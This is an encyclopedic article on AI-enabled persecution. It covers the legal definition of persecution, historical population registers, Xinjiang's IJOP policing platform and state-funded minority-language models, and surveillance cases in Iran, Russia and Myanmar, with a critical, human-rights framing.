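# AI-enabled persecution of targeted populations and safeguards against it

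## What counts as persecution, and where AI enters it

Persecution, in international law, is the deliberate and severe denial of basic rights to people because of the group they belong to. Like murder, torture, enslavement and deportation, it is a crime against humanity when it forms part of a large or organised attack on civilians. Persecution is AI-enabled when software helps to find and pick out the victims. The software may be a face-recognition camera system, a police database that merges a person's records into one file or, more recently, a general-purpose language model that companies sell to anyone with an account. The best-known case is Xinjiang in western China, where face-recognition cameras, forced collection of biometric data and police checkpoints serve the state's repression of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to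 Protect's *The Relationship between Digital Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2024). Safeguards are the steps that the companies behind the models take to prevent such use: writing rules, training models to refuse certain requests and watching for customers who break the rules.

### The legal definition

Most legal discussion starts from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 7(2)(g) defines persecution as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights", in breach of international law, because of a group's identity. Article 7(1)(h) requires that the persecution be based on one of the grounds it lists and be linked to other crimes. The opening words of article 7(1) also require that it be part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". An ICC prosecutor has to prove all of these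 elements.

The deprivation must be severe and affect fundamental rights. These rights include life, health, food and water, free expression, privacy and family life, and taking part in public affairs, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025). A single measure need not reach the threshold alone. In the *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that discriminatory laws and attacks on political, social or economic rights can amount to persecution based on their context and cumulative effect.

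The deprivation must be based on the victims' group identity. Article 7(1)(h) lists political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender grounds, and also covers other grounds universally recognized as impermissible under international law. Supporters of a banned party therefore have the same protection as an ethnic minority.

The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) generally requires that a person act with intent and knowledge. Persecution also requires a discriminatory reason, and the perpetrator must know of the wider attack. Software complicates this less than one might expect, because persecution mostly involves systems that work as their owners want. In *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) accept that there may be no crime where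 an AI system causes a harm that its operator did not intend, but they see no such difficulty when people use AI to persecute on purpose.

Lawyers disagree about whether and how persecution must be linked to other crimes. Article 7(1)(h) covers persecution only "in connection with" another act listed in article 7(1), such as murder or imprisonment, or with another crime that the ICC can try. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor interprets this broadly in its draft, requiring only that the persecution as a whole have a factual connection with at least one such act. The ABILA Study Group's *Persecution as a Crime Against Humanity* (2026), a brief from the American branch of the International Law Association, argues that the requirement has no basis in customary law and should be left out of a proposed UN convention. It traces the requirement to the Nuremberg Charter of 1945, whose drafters wanted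 to limit the trials to crimes committed after the war began, to weaken the objection that they were making law retroactively. The Allies dropped the requirement from their next statute four months later. Nearly all later tribunals also omitted it, as do Germany and at least 25 other countries. Although the brief is advocacy, it presents strong evidence for its position.

The ABILA Study Group notes that under the convention's current draft, Taliban decrees barring women from school and work would probably not count as persecution without evidence of some other listed act. Registering and watching a group tends to come before jailing it, so a definition that requires a link to another listed act applies to these early stages only once such an act has occurred. AI is most useful in those early stages. A model developer can leave the link requirement out of its usage policy, the published terms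 on what customers may not do.

The "attack" is a course of conduct in which people commit many of the listed acts under the policy of a state or organisation. It need not be military, and it can happen in peacetime. An individual's contribution can be small. An analyst who runs one search could satisfy this element if the search is part of the attack and the analyst knows of the attack.

### What lies just outside it

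An employer who rejects applicants because of their religion is discriminating, which most legal systems forbid, but one refusal is not a severe deprivation of fundamental rights. Discrimination can accumulate, as it did against Jews in Germany, where boycotts and laws restricting their work began in 1933 and the Nuremberg Laws took away their citizenship in 1935. Under the reasoning in *Kupreškić*, a court would weigh those measures together.

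Genocide requires an intent to physically or biologically destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A government that jails members of a minority until they give up their religion is persecuting them, but it is not committing genocide unless it also intends such destruction, because the legal definition does not cover forced assimilation alone. The standard definition also excludes political groups, though a few countries have added them in their own law.

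Persecution differs from ordinary policing in why the police want someone. Officers who compare a shop camera's picture of a robber with their file of past offenders are looking for a person because of an act. If they compare everyone leaving a mosque with the same file, and then detain people for having been there, they are acting on group membership. The distinction is harder to draw when a government outlaws a group's ordinary practices as extremism. Arrests then look like ordinary policing on paper, and the question is whether the offence describes any harm or only the group's way of life.

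Surveillance alone is also not persecution. A city that films all its streets may violate privacy, but it singles nobody out. Wilmshurst and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of persecution in which officials strip women of civil rights, authorise violence to enforce the rules, and use mass surveillance to make enforcement complete. Surveillance is a means of persecution in that case, but it can also be part of the deprivation of rights itself, because privacy is one of the rights at stake. One example in the prosecutor's draft is a campaign against an ethnic and religious group that includes electronic monitoring of every aspect of daily life.

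### Four steps, and three registers

The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson studied how governments have turned censuses and population registers against their own people. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), they concluded that in many large abuses the perpetrators need statistical systems to "define, find, and attack" a population that starts out dispersed. If "find" is split into locating and selecting, the process has four steps: sorting people into groups, locating the group's members, selecting individuals, and acting on them by arrest, deportation, killing or a lesser measure such as refusing a passport.

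Surveillance, the collection of data on people, provides information for every step in the chain. Identification means establishing who someone is or which group they belong to, so it includes sorting people and much of the work of locating them. Targeting means selecting people for action.

Different steps in persecution require different levels of detail in the data. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish macrodata (totals for a country or large city), mesodata (totals for areas as small as a village or a city block) and microdata (records on named persons). National totals have little operational use. Block totals are enough for soldiers to know where to go, but selecting individuals requires names.

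In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics office, described a new population register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". It was meant to simplify town administration and support social research, and it recorded religion with no harm intended. Germany invaded in 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who ran the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the matching identity cards helped the authorities seize people for deportation. About 73 percent of Dutch Jews died, against 40 percent of Jews in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The countries differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the register's effect. Better evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. The best explanation that Seltzer and Anderson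 find is that the refugees avoided registration. Shortly after the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the register.

The 1940 US census asked about race. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau began publishing special tables on people of Japanese ancestry. It then gave the army figures for individual census tracts and maps showing the number of Japanese Americans on each block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal and internment. In 2001, Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that the bureau had also released names, but in 2007 they reported documents showing that it had done so in 1943. Confidentiality law protected individual records, but the army hardly needed names for the first sweep because the block maps showed where Japanese Americans lived. In 1942 Congress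 passed a bill setting aside the census protections, which the bureau's director had signalled a willingness to ignore even before the bill.

In the 1930s, Belgian administrators in Rwanda used a population register to fix everyone as Hutu or Tutsi, categories that had been rather fluid. They did this to favour the Tutsi. The register and identity cards stayed in use after the Belgians switched their support to the Hutu in 1959 and after independence in 1962. Up to April 1994, local offices still sent the capital monthly reports listing births, deaths and house moves by ethnicity. The organisers of the genocide used this information to plan and carry out killings of Tutsi, and at roadblocks the ethnic entry on a card could decide whether its holder lived. In 2001 it was still unclear exactly how they had used the register.

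In the twentieth-century cases they studied, Seltzer and Anderson judged that bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal explained officials' complicity better than ideology or fear did, but they warned that the cases may not be representative. They do not conclude that states should stop counting minorities. Some of the groups at risk want the data, because it exposes discrimination and supports programmes to correct it, and prosecutors have used population statistics to convict perpetrators.

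### Where AI systems do the work

Three kinds of system matter most, and each can contribute at more than one step.

| Step | Face recognition | Data-fusion platform | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sort | A related program guesses ethnicity from a face | Infers group from registry entries, contacts or travel | Infers faith or politics from posts and notes |
| Locate | Matches passers-by to stored photographs | Joins addresses, phones and checkpoint records | Pulls names and places out of text |
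| Select | Little role | Flags people by rule or score | Summarises files and ranks people |
| Act | Alerts officers at a gate | Sends names to officers | Drafts reports, orders or threats |

Face recognition solves the old problem of connecting a body to a record. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona in the 1880s, the US authorities made each man wear a numbered brass tag that matched an entry in a book. An officer looking for poachers walked down the line, read the tags and picked out the men. Face recognition uses the face instead of a tag. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, is trained to convert photographs of the same person into similar lists of numbers. To identify a stranger, the system compares the list from the stranger's photograph with every list in a gallery and reports those that are close enough.

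The operator sets the threshold for how close a match must be. A strict threshold causes the system to miss people, while a loose one produces false matches, and their number grows with the size of the gallery. If the system confuses two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search against a million photographs will return about ten wrong people. A police force willing to arrest the wrong person can set a loose threshold so that it misses fewer of the people it is looking for.

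A data-fusion platform joins records from many sources into one file per person. It matches them on shared details such as an identity number, a phone or a number plate, and where no detail matches exactly, it estimates whether two records concern the same person. The platform then applies rules or scores to the joined files. A rule might flag anyone who belongs to a certain minority and has applied for a passport. Joining the records makes this selection possible, even though each record may be harmless in the office that holds it.

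Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. Persecutors can use them on material that doesn't fit into a table, such as social media posts, informants' reports, interrogation notes and sermons in a minority language. A model can translate these, extract the names, guess each writer's beliefs and summarise the results for an officer. It can also write the code for the other two systems. Newspapers and hospitals use the same abilities, so a model built for ordinary work can also be used for persecution.

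Inference of this sort weakens what Seltzer and Anderson call the ultimate safeguard, which is to not collect or keep data that ties a person to a vulnerable group. Deleting religion from a register, as the Dutch could, protects people less when software can estimate it from names, contacts and posts, although these estimates contain errors that a register of declared religion would not.

### Who is involved

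The state agency chooses the group and carries out the arrests. A contractor builds or runs the system for the agency. Vendors sell the parts, such as cameras, matching software and databases. The model developer trains a general AI model and offers it to others, often without a contract with the agency. One company can fill several roles. The developer is usually furthest from the victims, but it may see more than a camera vendor does, because every request to a model running on the developer's own servers goes through them.

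The ICC can try an executive or engineer but not a company or an AI system, because the Rome Statute applies only to natural persons. To convict someone of assisting a crime, the prosecutor must show that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and Wilmshurst and colleagues expect that many heads of digital services would escape liability on that ground. They contrast this with the head of a home-grown provider that an authoritarian leader develops to serve the regime's criminal policies. Other grounds for liability require less. Someone who contributes to a group's crime can be liable if they know what the group intends, and in the United Kingdom a person who means to assist a crime can be guilty even if they don't care whether it happens.

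A company's knowledge therefore matters a great deal. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's final *Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) provides that prosecutors may write directly to a company or an employee to put them on notice of their alleged involvement and press them to stop. Anyone who continues after receiving such a letter will find it hard to claim they did not know.

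## How Chinese policing systems select Uyghurs and other minorities

Police in Xinjiang began to set up the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in 2016. It combined records on the region's residents, used rules to flag some of these people and sent officers to question them. The authorities held many of them without charge in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites estimates that the camps held up to one million people, at a time when Xinjiang had 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Later that year, Yang (2019), writing in the Financial Times, put the number at about 1.8 million.

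The government describes all this as part of the "Strike Hard" campaign it began in May 2014 against terrorism. A subsidiary of CETC, a large state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform.

### How outsiders learned what it does

An early account, Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018), drew on interviews, local officials' reports, and procurement notices that the Xinjiang police had posted since August 2016. Two interviewees had seen the platform generate on-screen lists of people for the police to round up.

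Human Rights Watch then obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officers to the platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the November 2017 version by taking it apart and reading its code to work out what it does. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers. They could rebuild many of the forms that officers see, but could learn little about the central system that sends out the tasks.

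The third piece of evidence is a spreadsheet naming more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service received it from an anonymous source in Xinjiang and shared it with Human Rights Watch, whose *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyzes it.

### The data that went in

Some of the data came from cameras, a few with face recognition or night vision, which police put in places they considered sensitive, such as supermarkets, schools and the homes of religious figures. "Wifi sniffers" picked up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints sent the platform number plates and identity-card numbers, and some had walk-through gates that read the serial numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. From July 2016, drivers at some petrol stations had to swipe an identity card before they could fill up. The platform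 also drew on existing records of vehicle ownership, health, family planning and banking.

People collected much of the data, though. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit households. According to official reports Human Rights Watch collected, a family might get a visit every day or every two months, depending on how politically "untrustworthy" it seemed. A businessman in Urumqi, the regional capital, shared a form he had to fill in for the platform in 2017. He had to state how many times a day he prayed, which mosque he used, whether he had travelled to any of 26 "sensitive" countries and whether he was a Uyghur.

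The app linked the information officers collected to the person's national identity number. Because the state demands the same number at checkpoints, petrol pumps and front doors, it has little need to guess which records belong to the same person.

### What raised a flag

When officers recorded someone in the street or in a camp, the app prompted them to record whether the person belonged to one of 36 "person types". Several types concerned religion: unofficial imams, people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others concerned a person's own police record or a relative's. Many described ordinary life, such as seldom using the front door, giving up a smartphone, having too many children or staying away from activities the Party organised.

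The platform also generated flags itself, by comparing records. These examples come from the app that Human Rights Watch analysed:

| Record | What raised the flag | What the officer had to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petrol station | The driver is not the car's registered owner | Whether the driver borrowed, bought, rented or hired the car |
| Electricity meter | The household uses more than is "normal" | Whether there are new appliances, building work, farming or suspicious tools |
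| Phone, identity card or car | It has gone "off-grid" | Whether the owner has moved, left Xinjiang, fallen ill or disappeared |
| Travel record | The person has been abroad "for too long" | Where, why and with which foreign contacts |
| Phone account | A relative has a new number | Why the relative needed it |

As the last row shows, people could come under suspicion because of whom they knew or were related to. The app had a category for people with ties to anyone who was abroad, on the run, under special watch or connected with a case. Another covered the relatives of people who had left the country three days earlier. The app also listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a user does online.

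Most of these rules mention neither ethnicity nor religion, and Human Rights Watch believes that the platform collected data on everyone in Xinjiang, including Han Chinese, China's majority ethnic group. It still filled camps with Turkic Muslims, partly because some rules work as stand-ins for identity. A Uyghur or Kazakh family is more likely than a Han one to have given money to a mosque or to have relatives in Turkey or Kazakhstan. Officials also knew people's ethnicity. One interviewee had seen a screen in a neighbourhood office that showed, for every Uyghur in the district, whether the authorities trusted or had detained them. A prosecutor could not prove the discriminatory motive that persecution requires from the code alone, and would also need evidence of how officials used it.

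### The officer's task

A flag reached an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". The officer read the description, found the person or a relative, asked the questions on the form and picked answers from drop-down menus. The officer then had to mark whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. One sample mission in the code is to check whether a certain man still lives in Urumqi and to investigate his family. Another sample text describes someone who keeps appearing in "inappropriate locations" and shows strong religiousness.

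Officers also often searched phones. When they questioned someone who had stayed abroad too long, the app prompted them to look for VPNs, harmful web pages, violent videos and "unusual" software, meaning software few people use. Residents told Human Rights Watch that they did not know what the rules banned. One woman's husband told the police that WhatsApp was already on his phone when he bought it abroad. They asked for the receipt, she sent it, and shortly afterwards they took him to a camp.

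The platform had more gaps than its builders advertised. It seems that it could lose track of people the state was holding, because the menu of possible reasons for an identity card going off-grid included that its holder was in criminal detention or political education.

The app also monitored the officers. It logged their location when they filed information and scored them on the tasks they completed. They were supposed to act on each list the same day, and one official described colleagues whose eyes were red from the work. Falling behind was risky, especially for minority officers, because the authorities running the campaign also detained officials they considered disloyal.

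### From flag to detention

Officials compared the platform's lists with other information, such as how a person behaved in "study meetings". Two reports by home-visit teams state the principle for detaining people: those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". An interviewee said that the police detained and investigated the people on the lists for as long as they liked, then sent some to prison and others to political education. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or judges had any part in these decisions, which police and other officials made by themselves.

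The process was faster at checkpoints, where the platform alerted officers to people it had "matched" by identity card, phone or face. Each alert included an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an immediate arrest.

The authorities confined some people to their homes or home districts, or kept them out of public places, instead of sending them to camps. The police held one man, Alim, in a detention centre for several weeks and then released him as innocent. He moved around freely for a week, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that he had better stay at home.

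Officials detained about two-thirds of the people the platform flagged in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Of the 24,412 people flagged, they sent 15,683 to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention, according to a police bulletin in the leaked files that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. That week was at the height of the campaign, so the share may have been lower at other times.

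The Aksu spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", gives reasons for detention; "trainee" is the official word for a camp inmate. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform had apparently flagged the people on the list, that officials had then evaluated them, and that the vast majority had been detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The list contains only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many flags they dismissed. Another leak, a police database obtained by The Intercept (2021), shows that the authorities also flagged former residents as terrorists for applying for asylum abroad.

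### Did AI choose the detainees?

Many news reports said that software chose which people the police targeted. VICE's *How China Uses AI to Identify 'Suspicious' Muslims for Predictive Policing* said that the platform "uses artificial intelligence to compile lists" of suspects. The German broadcaster DW wrote in its coverage of the Aksu list that a computer program had selected Uyghurs for arrest. This claim goes further than Human Rights Watch's findings because it leaves out the officials who evaluated people after the software flagged them.

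Judging from the app, much of the platform appears to consist of simple conditional statements ("if a, then b"), such as an instruction to investigate if the driver is not the car's owner. A programmer could have written such rules in the 1970s. Human Rights Watch thought the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed, but could not tell how far the central system used more advanced analysis.

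Yang went further and found no evidence that AI made decisions about individuals, although it did help collect the data. Part of her argument is that training a program to spot terrorists requires examples of terrorists, and in Xinjiang officials applied that label to people who had held private religious gatherings. The builders would also have to set a penalty for wrong answers. A state that locks up 1.8 million people doesn't seem to mind wrong answers, so Yang argues that it doesn't need AI.

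Most of this is convincing, but the last step goes too far. Police who don't care about accuracy may still want a program that produces names quickly.

There is evidence that the authorities wanted more than simple rules. CETC announced in March 2016 that it had a contract for a program to predict terrorism from everyday behaviour. Researchers with links to the company and the Xinjiang police published work on judging how threatening people are from their electricity use, and in 2017 the same institutions helped set up a laboratory in Urumqi. None of this shows what methods the platform used in practice. A police researcher who worked on a similar system in Kashgar prefecture gave the example of officers visiting a person who usually buys 5 kilos of fertiliser and suddenly buys 15, a change that a fixed threshold is enough to detect.

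AI had a clear role in identification. Cameras recognised faces, and the app used software from the Chinese company Face++ to check whether a face matched the photograph on an identity card. New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China* adds that police contractors searched phones with AI-enabled recovery tools. But the known evidence suggests that people were selected by rules and by officials under pressure. That pressure is well documented, although the app contains no numerical detention quota and instead scored officers on tasks completed. An order to take everyone who "ought to be taken" can have much the same effect as a quota, with no upper limit.

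All of this describes the platform between 2016 and 2019. It relied on an enormous amount of human labour, and Human Rights Watch doubted at the time that the authorities could sustain this without more automation.

### The UN assessment and China's reply

In an August 2022 assessment of Xinjiang, the UN human rights office concluded that the authorities had committed serious human rights violations in the name of fighting terrorism and extremism. It also concluded that their arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch's *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026) states that it does amount to crimes against humanity.

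The Chinese government rejected the assessment, saying it was based on disinformation and lies by anti-China forces. It maintains that the camps were vocational training centres and that its campaign was lawful counter-terrorism. Xinjiang had suffered violent attacks, including the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014, and the government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years. But Chinese law defines extremism so broadly that it covers "abnormal" beards.

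The police's own software is also hard to reconcile with the official account. Only one form in the pages that Human Rights Watch examined appeared to use the word "terrorism", and most of the behaviour that the platform checked for had no clear connection with violence. The database that The Intercept obtained suggests that some people in re-education had fixed terms, which does not fit easily with the claim that they could leave after completing their training.

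### What the state has bought since

Many of the camps have since closed, according to Financial Times reporting cited in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader*. The authorities have continued to buy surveillance equipment. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, examined government purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng (2026) report in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* that there were more than 346,000 of these records.

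That number is a poor measure of the amount of surveillance, because most of the records concern other things. C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and kept only records that contained at least two (Introvigne 2026, *The Paper Trail of Repression*). This left 368 contracts in Xinjiang, and police bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of them, or 15 percent. Other bodies signed most of these Xinjiang contracts, although Kondi calls the police the primary buyers of surveillance equipment across the four regions. The true number of contracts is probably higher, since the state may not publish its most sensitive purchases. The records also cover different years in different regions, so comparisons between regions are rough.

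The wording of the documents is more informative than the totals. Tatlow and Feng quote the phrase "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". Such an alarm would select people directly by ethnicity, whereas the IJOP's rules mostly selected Uyghurs through proxies such as having foreign relatives. However, a purchasing record shows only what an agency asked for, not whether the product worked or how officers used it.

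Kondi found the same pattern of surveillance in Inner Mongolia, although Mongols are not among the "Five Poisons", the Communist Party's name for the groups it regards as the greatest threats. Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies, handle most of the projects, which weakens sanctions that name only manufacturers. Some foreign companies are still suppliers. A Hong Kong subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for fingerprint and palm-print systems for the city's police.

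### Language models for Uyghur and Tibetan

The IJOP could register that someone had WhatsApp, but understanding what people wrote in Uyghur required someone who could read the language. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a state effort to automate that work. When the study was written, commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, were poor at minority languages. Official statistics count about 12 million Uyghurs in China, roughly half that number each of Tibetans and Mongolians, and fewer than 2 million Koreans. These groups are too small to make specialised models profitable, so the state pays to develop them.

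One centre of this work is a national laboratory that the education ministry established at Minzu University in Beijing in 2023. It builds language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean and uses them to study public opinion. Its researchers collect posts, sort them by topic, and extract keywords and sentiment from text, pictures, emoticons and video. They want to combine these steps in a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that follows trends and gives early warning. The laboratory says on its website that the project is needed to stop people with "ulterior motives" from undermining ethnic unity.

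The laboratory's own descriptions are strong evidence of the systems' purpose, but the evidence that they are in use is weaker. Ryan and colleagues report that the state is developing such systems and in some cases testing them, but they do not connect any arrest to one. Tibet may be moving towards wider use. In September 2025, the regional branch of China Mobile sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei servers.

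The laboratory also wants to monitor speakers of these languages in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. Many of them are beyond the reach of Xinjiang's checkpoints, but software could still scan their public posts. State-linked users have also turned to American AI models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

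### The Ethnic Unity Law

On 12 March 2026 China's legislature adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect on 1 July. It bans acts that "undermine ethnic unity or create ethnic division", and Amnesty International objects in *China: New 'ethnic unity' law set to entrench assimilation of minority groups* (2026) that the law defines neither term. According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *China's 'Ethnic Unity' Law is Already Harming Uyghurs*, the law also requires parents to teach their children to love the Communist Party, replaces bilingual education with Mandarin from preschool, and obliges religious institutions to make their faith more Chinese.

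Xinhua's *Unity doesn't mean uniformity* (2026), an explainer from the state news agency, presents the law as balancing a common language with the protected right to use minority languages. It cites experts who consider the law broadly consistent with a UN treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed the treaty in 1998 but never ratified it. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, disagrees and has called for the law's repeal, according to the news report *China's ethnic unity law denounced as 'forced assimilation' by rights groups* (2026).

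The law affects who is selected because it can make flagged behaviour an offence. In 2017 the police detained people for behaviour that was not a crime under Chinese law. An official who finds a post defending Uyghur-language schools can now cite a national statute. That makes it harder for outsiders, including companies whose software the police use, to recognise the case as persecution.

The law may also affect people abroad. Senior officials said on 24 June that parts of it apply outside China, and Amnesty International has documented surveillance of diaspora communities and pressure on critics' families at home. Wang (2026) argues in *China's ethnic unity law aims to rejuvenate and defend, not repress* that the clause on conduct abroad covers only acts that endanger national security. How much that limit protects people depends on what Beijing counts as a danger. In 2014 a Chinese court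 sentenced Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist whose work Amnesty International regards as peaceful, to life in prison.

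## Face recognition, registries and target lists in other countries

Outsiders know the Xinjiang platform unusually well because they have obtained its app and some of its files. The evidence on similar systems in Iran, Russia, Myanmar, the Palestinian territories and the United States is patchier. Some of it comes from official announcements and court records, but several well-known claims about the use of AI rest on anonymous sources or on inference.

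### Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. The best-documented tool for enforcing it is Nazer, a phone app that relies on informants and the vehicle registry rather than face recognition. Police officers and vetted members of the public use it to report women they have seen without a hijab in a car, entering the place, date, time and number plate. The app flags the car to the police and texts the registered owner a warning that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores it. A UN fact-finding mission obtained a copy of the app and describes it in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). Since September 2024, the app has also covered taxis, ambulances and public transport. Because the name comes from the vehicle registry, the warning goes to the owner even if someone else was driving.

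In April 2024, Iranian authorities also flew camera drones over Tehran and the south of the country to look for women without headscarves, and they reportedly installed face-recognition software at the gate of a Tehran university. Police can identify people by combining camera footage with phone data and contactless card readings, according to the Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women*.

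Most women the state selects receive a warning. Officials counted more than 97,500 public warnings over the New Year holiday in 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Arrests are rarer. One rights organisation recorded at least 618 in 2024 under a police campaign called the Noor plan. Courts have fined women and sentenced some to flogging based on police reports and pictures.

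Iran also hunts protesters. Demonstrations over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. The government put the number of deaths at 3,117, while a rights organisation that the UN mission considers credible estimated more than 7,000. By a similar estimate, over 50,000 people had been arrested by mid-February. The search continued in October, according to Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), which draws on more than 75 interviews. Intelligence officers had threatened to arrest the mother of a 23-year-old woman in Istanbul because of the daughter's Instagram posts.

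It is hard to tell how much face recognition contributed to this. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, notes that for years no journalist could document how the Iranian technology worked. The cybersecurity researcher Nima Fatemi thinks the authorities used FindFace, a Russian program, during the killings of January 2026, but The Markaz Review adds that this is impossible to verify on the ground. A month earlier, Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) had judged full face recognition to be beyond Iran's technical capacity. On this view, the state relies instead on ordinary cameras, phone records and the national identity database.

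My Privacy Blog's *The Digital Iron Curtain* gives a second-hand account of New York Times reporting in which interrogators showed detainees face matches, phone-mast records and screenshots of their posts. Even if that is accurate, the phone records could have placed the detainees at a protest without the face matches. Iranian units have also used Claude, a commercial language model.

The government says it distinguishes protest from riot, as Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, did on 3 January 2026. A police commander denied that officers had fired on protesters, but witnesses interviewed by the mission contradict him. President Masoud Pezeshkian promised before taking office to ease enforcement of the dress rules, and by March 2026 he had not signed a harsher hijab law, but the existing rules still apply. The government has never let the mission into the country, and by March it had replied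 to 12 of 44 requests for information.

The mission concluded in 2026 that Iran was committing gender persecution as a crime against humanity. It based this on hijab enforcement, the death penalty and killings of women that the state fails to prevent or punish, so surveillance is only one of the means of persecution. It inferred a state policy from official statements, court rulings and the impunity of perpetrators. It also found that the state persecutes Baha'is, Kurds, Ahvazi Arabs and Baluch. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the mission reported in September that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces". The evidence therefore satisfies the elements of persecution to the UN investigators' standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", but a criminal court would need more to convict anyone.

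### Russia

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of this on a public Telegram channel. According to Glukhin, they then used face recognition twice. They first ran screenshots from the channel through it to identify him, and collected metro camera recordings of his journey. Several days later, he said, they used live face recognition to locate him in the metro, where officers arrested him (*Glukhin v. Russia*, European Court of Human Rights, 2023). The police needed both uses because searching stored pictures can identify a person without showing where he is now.

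A Russian court fined Glukhin for failing to give notice of his demonstration. By August 2023, campaigners knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used face recognition against dissenters. In 141 of them, the police detained someone as a precaution. People detained this way have not yet done anything that day, so the system is selecting them for their record or their expected opinions.

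Glukhin could not prove that the police had used the software, because only the police had the records. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account anyway, because it saw no other explanation for how fast the police had found him, the government did not deny using the software, and there were many reports of similar cases. This is a sensible way to treat secret systems, but it works only where a court will draw conclusions from a government's silence.

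The Russian government argued that its law allowed the police to process the data. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights had doubts about such a broadly worded law and found no "pressing social need" for using intrusive face recognition technology on a peaceful protester. It ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. Cocito (2024) explains in *Glukhin v. Russia* that police may still use the technology if detailed rules and safeguards against arbitrary use are in place.

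The ruling has had little practical force. Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use* notes that the court bound Russia only for events up to 16 September 2022. People arrested since then therefore cannot bring the same case. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, citing Le Monde, reports in *Iran Deploys Russian-Made FindFace Software to Build Massive Domestic Surveillance State* that Iran now has FindFace, the Russian facial recognition software that Russia used for crowd surveillance at the 2018 World Cup.

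Nobody has shown that the Russian face-recognition cases amount to persecution. The police clearly pursued Glukhin for his political opinions, but a fine is not a severe deprivation of fundamental rights. A prosecutor would have to connect hundreds of such arrests with long prison sentences and other abuses, and show that together they amount to an attack on civilians. The Strasbourg judges had no reason to consider this, because their court rules on states' violations of individual rights, not crimes.

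### Myanmar

The persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people in western Myanmar, shows how much a state can do with paper records. A 1982 law left most of them without citizenship. Officials later issued them separate cards that marked their status as doubtful, and kept lists of who lived in each household. In August 2017 the army attacked Rohingya villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. The army did not need an algorithm to find them, because the state had registered them separately from their neighbours for decades and most of them lived in separate villages.

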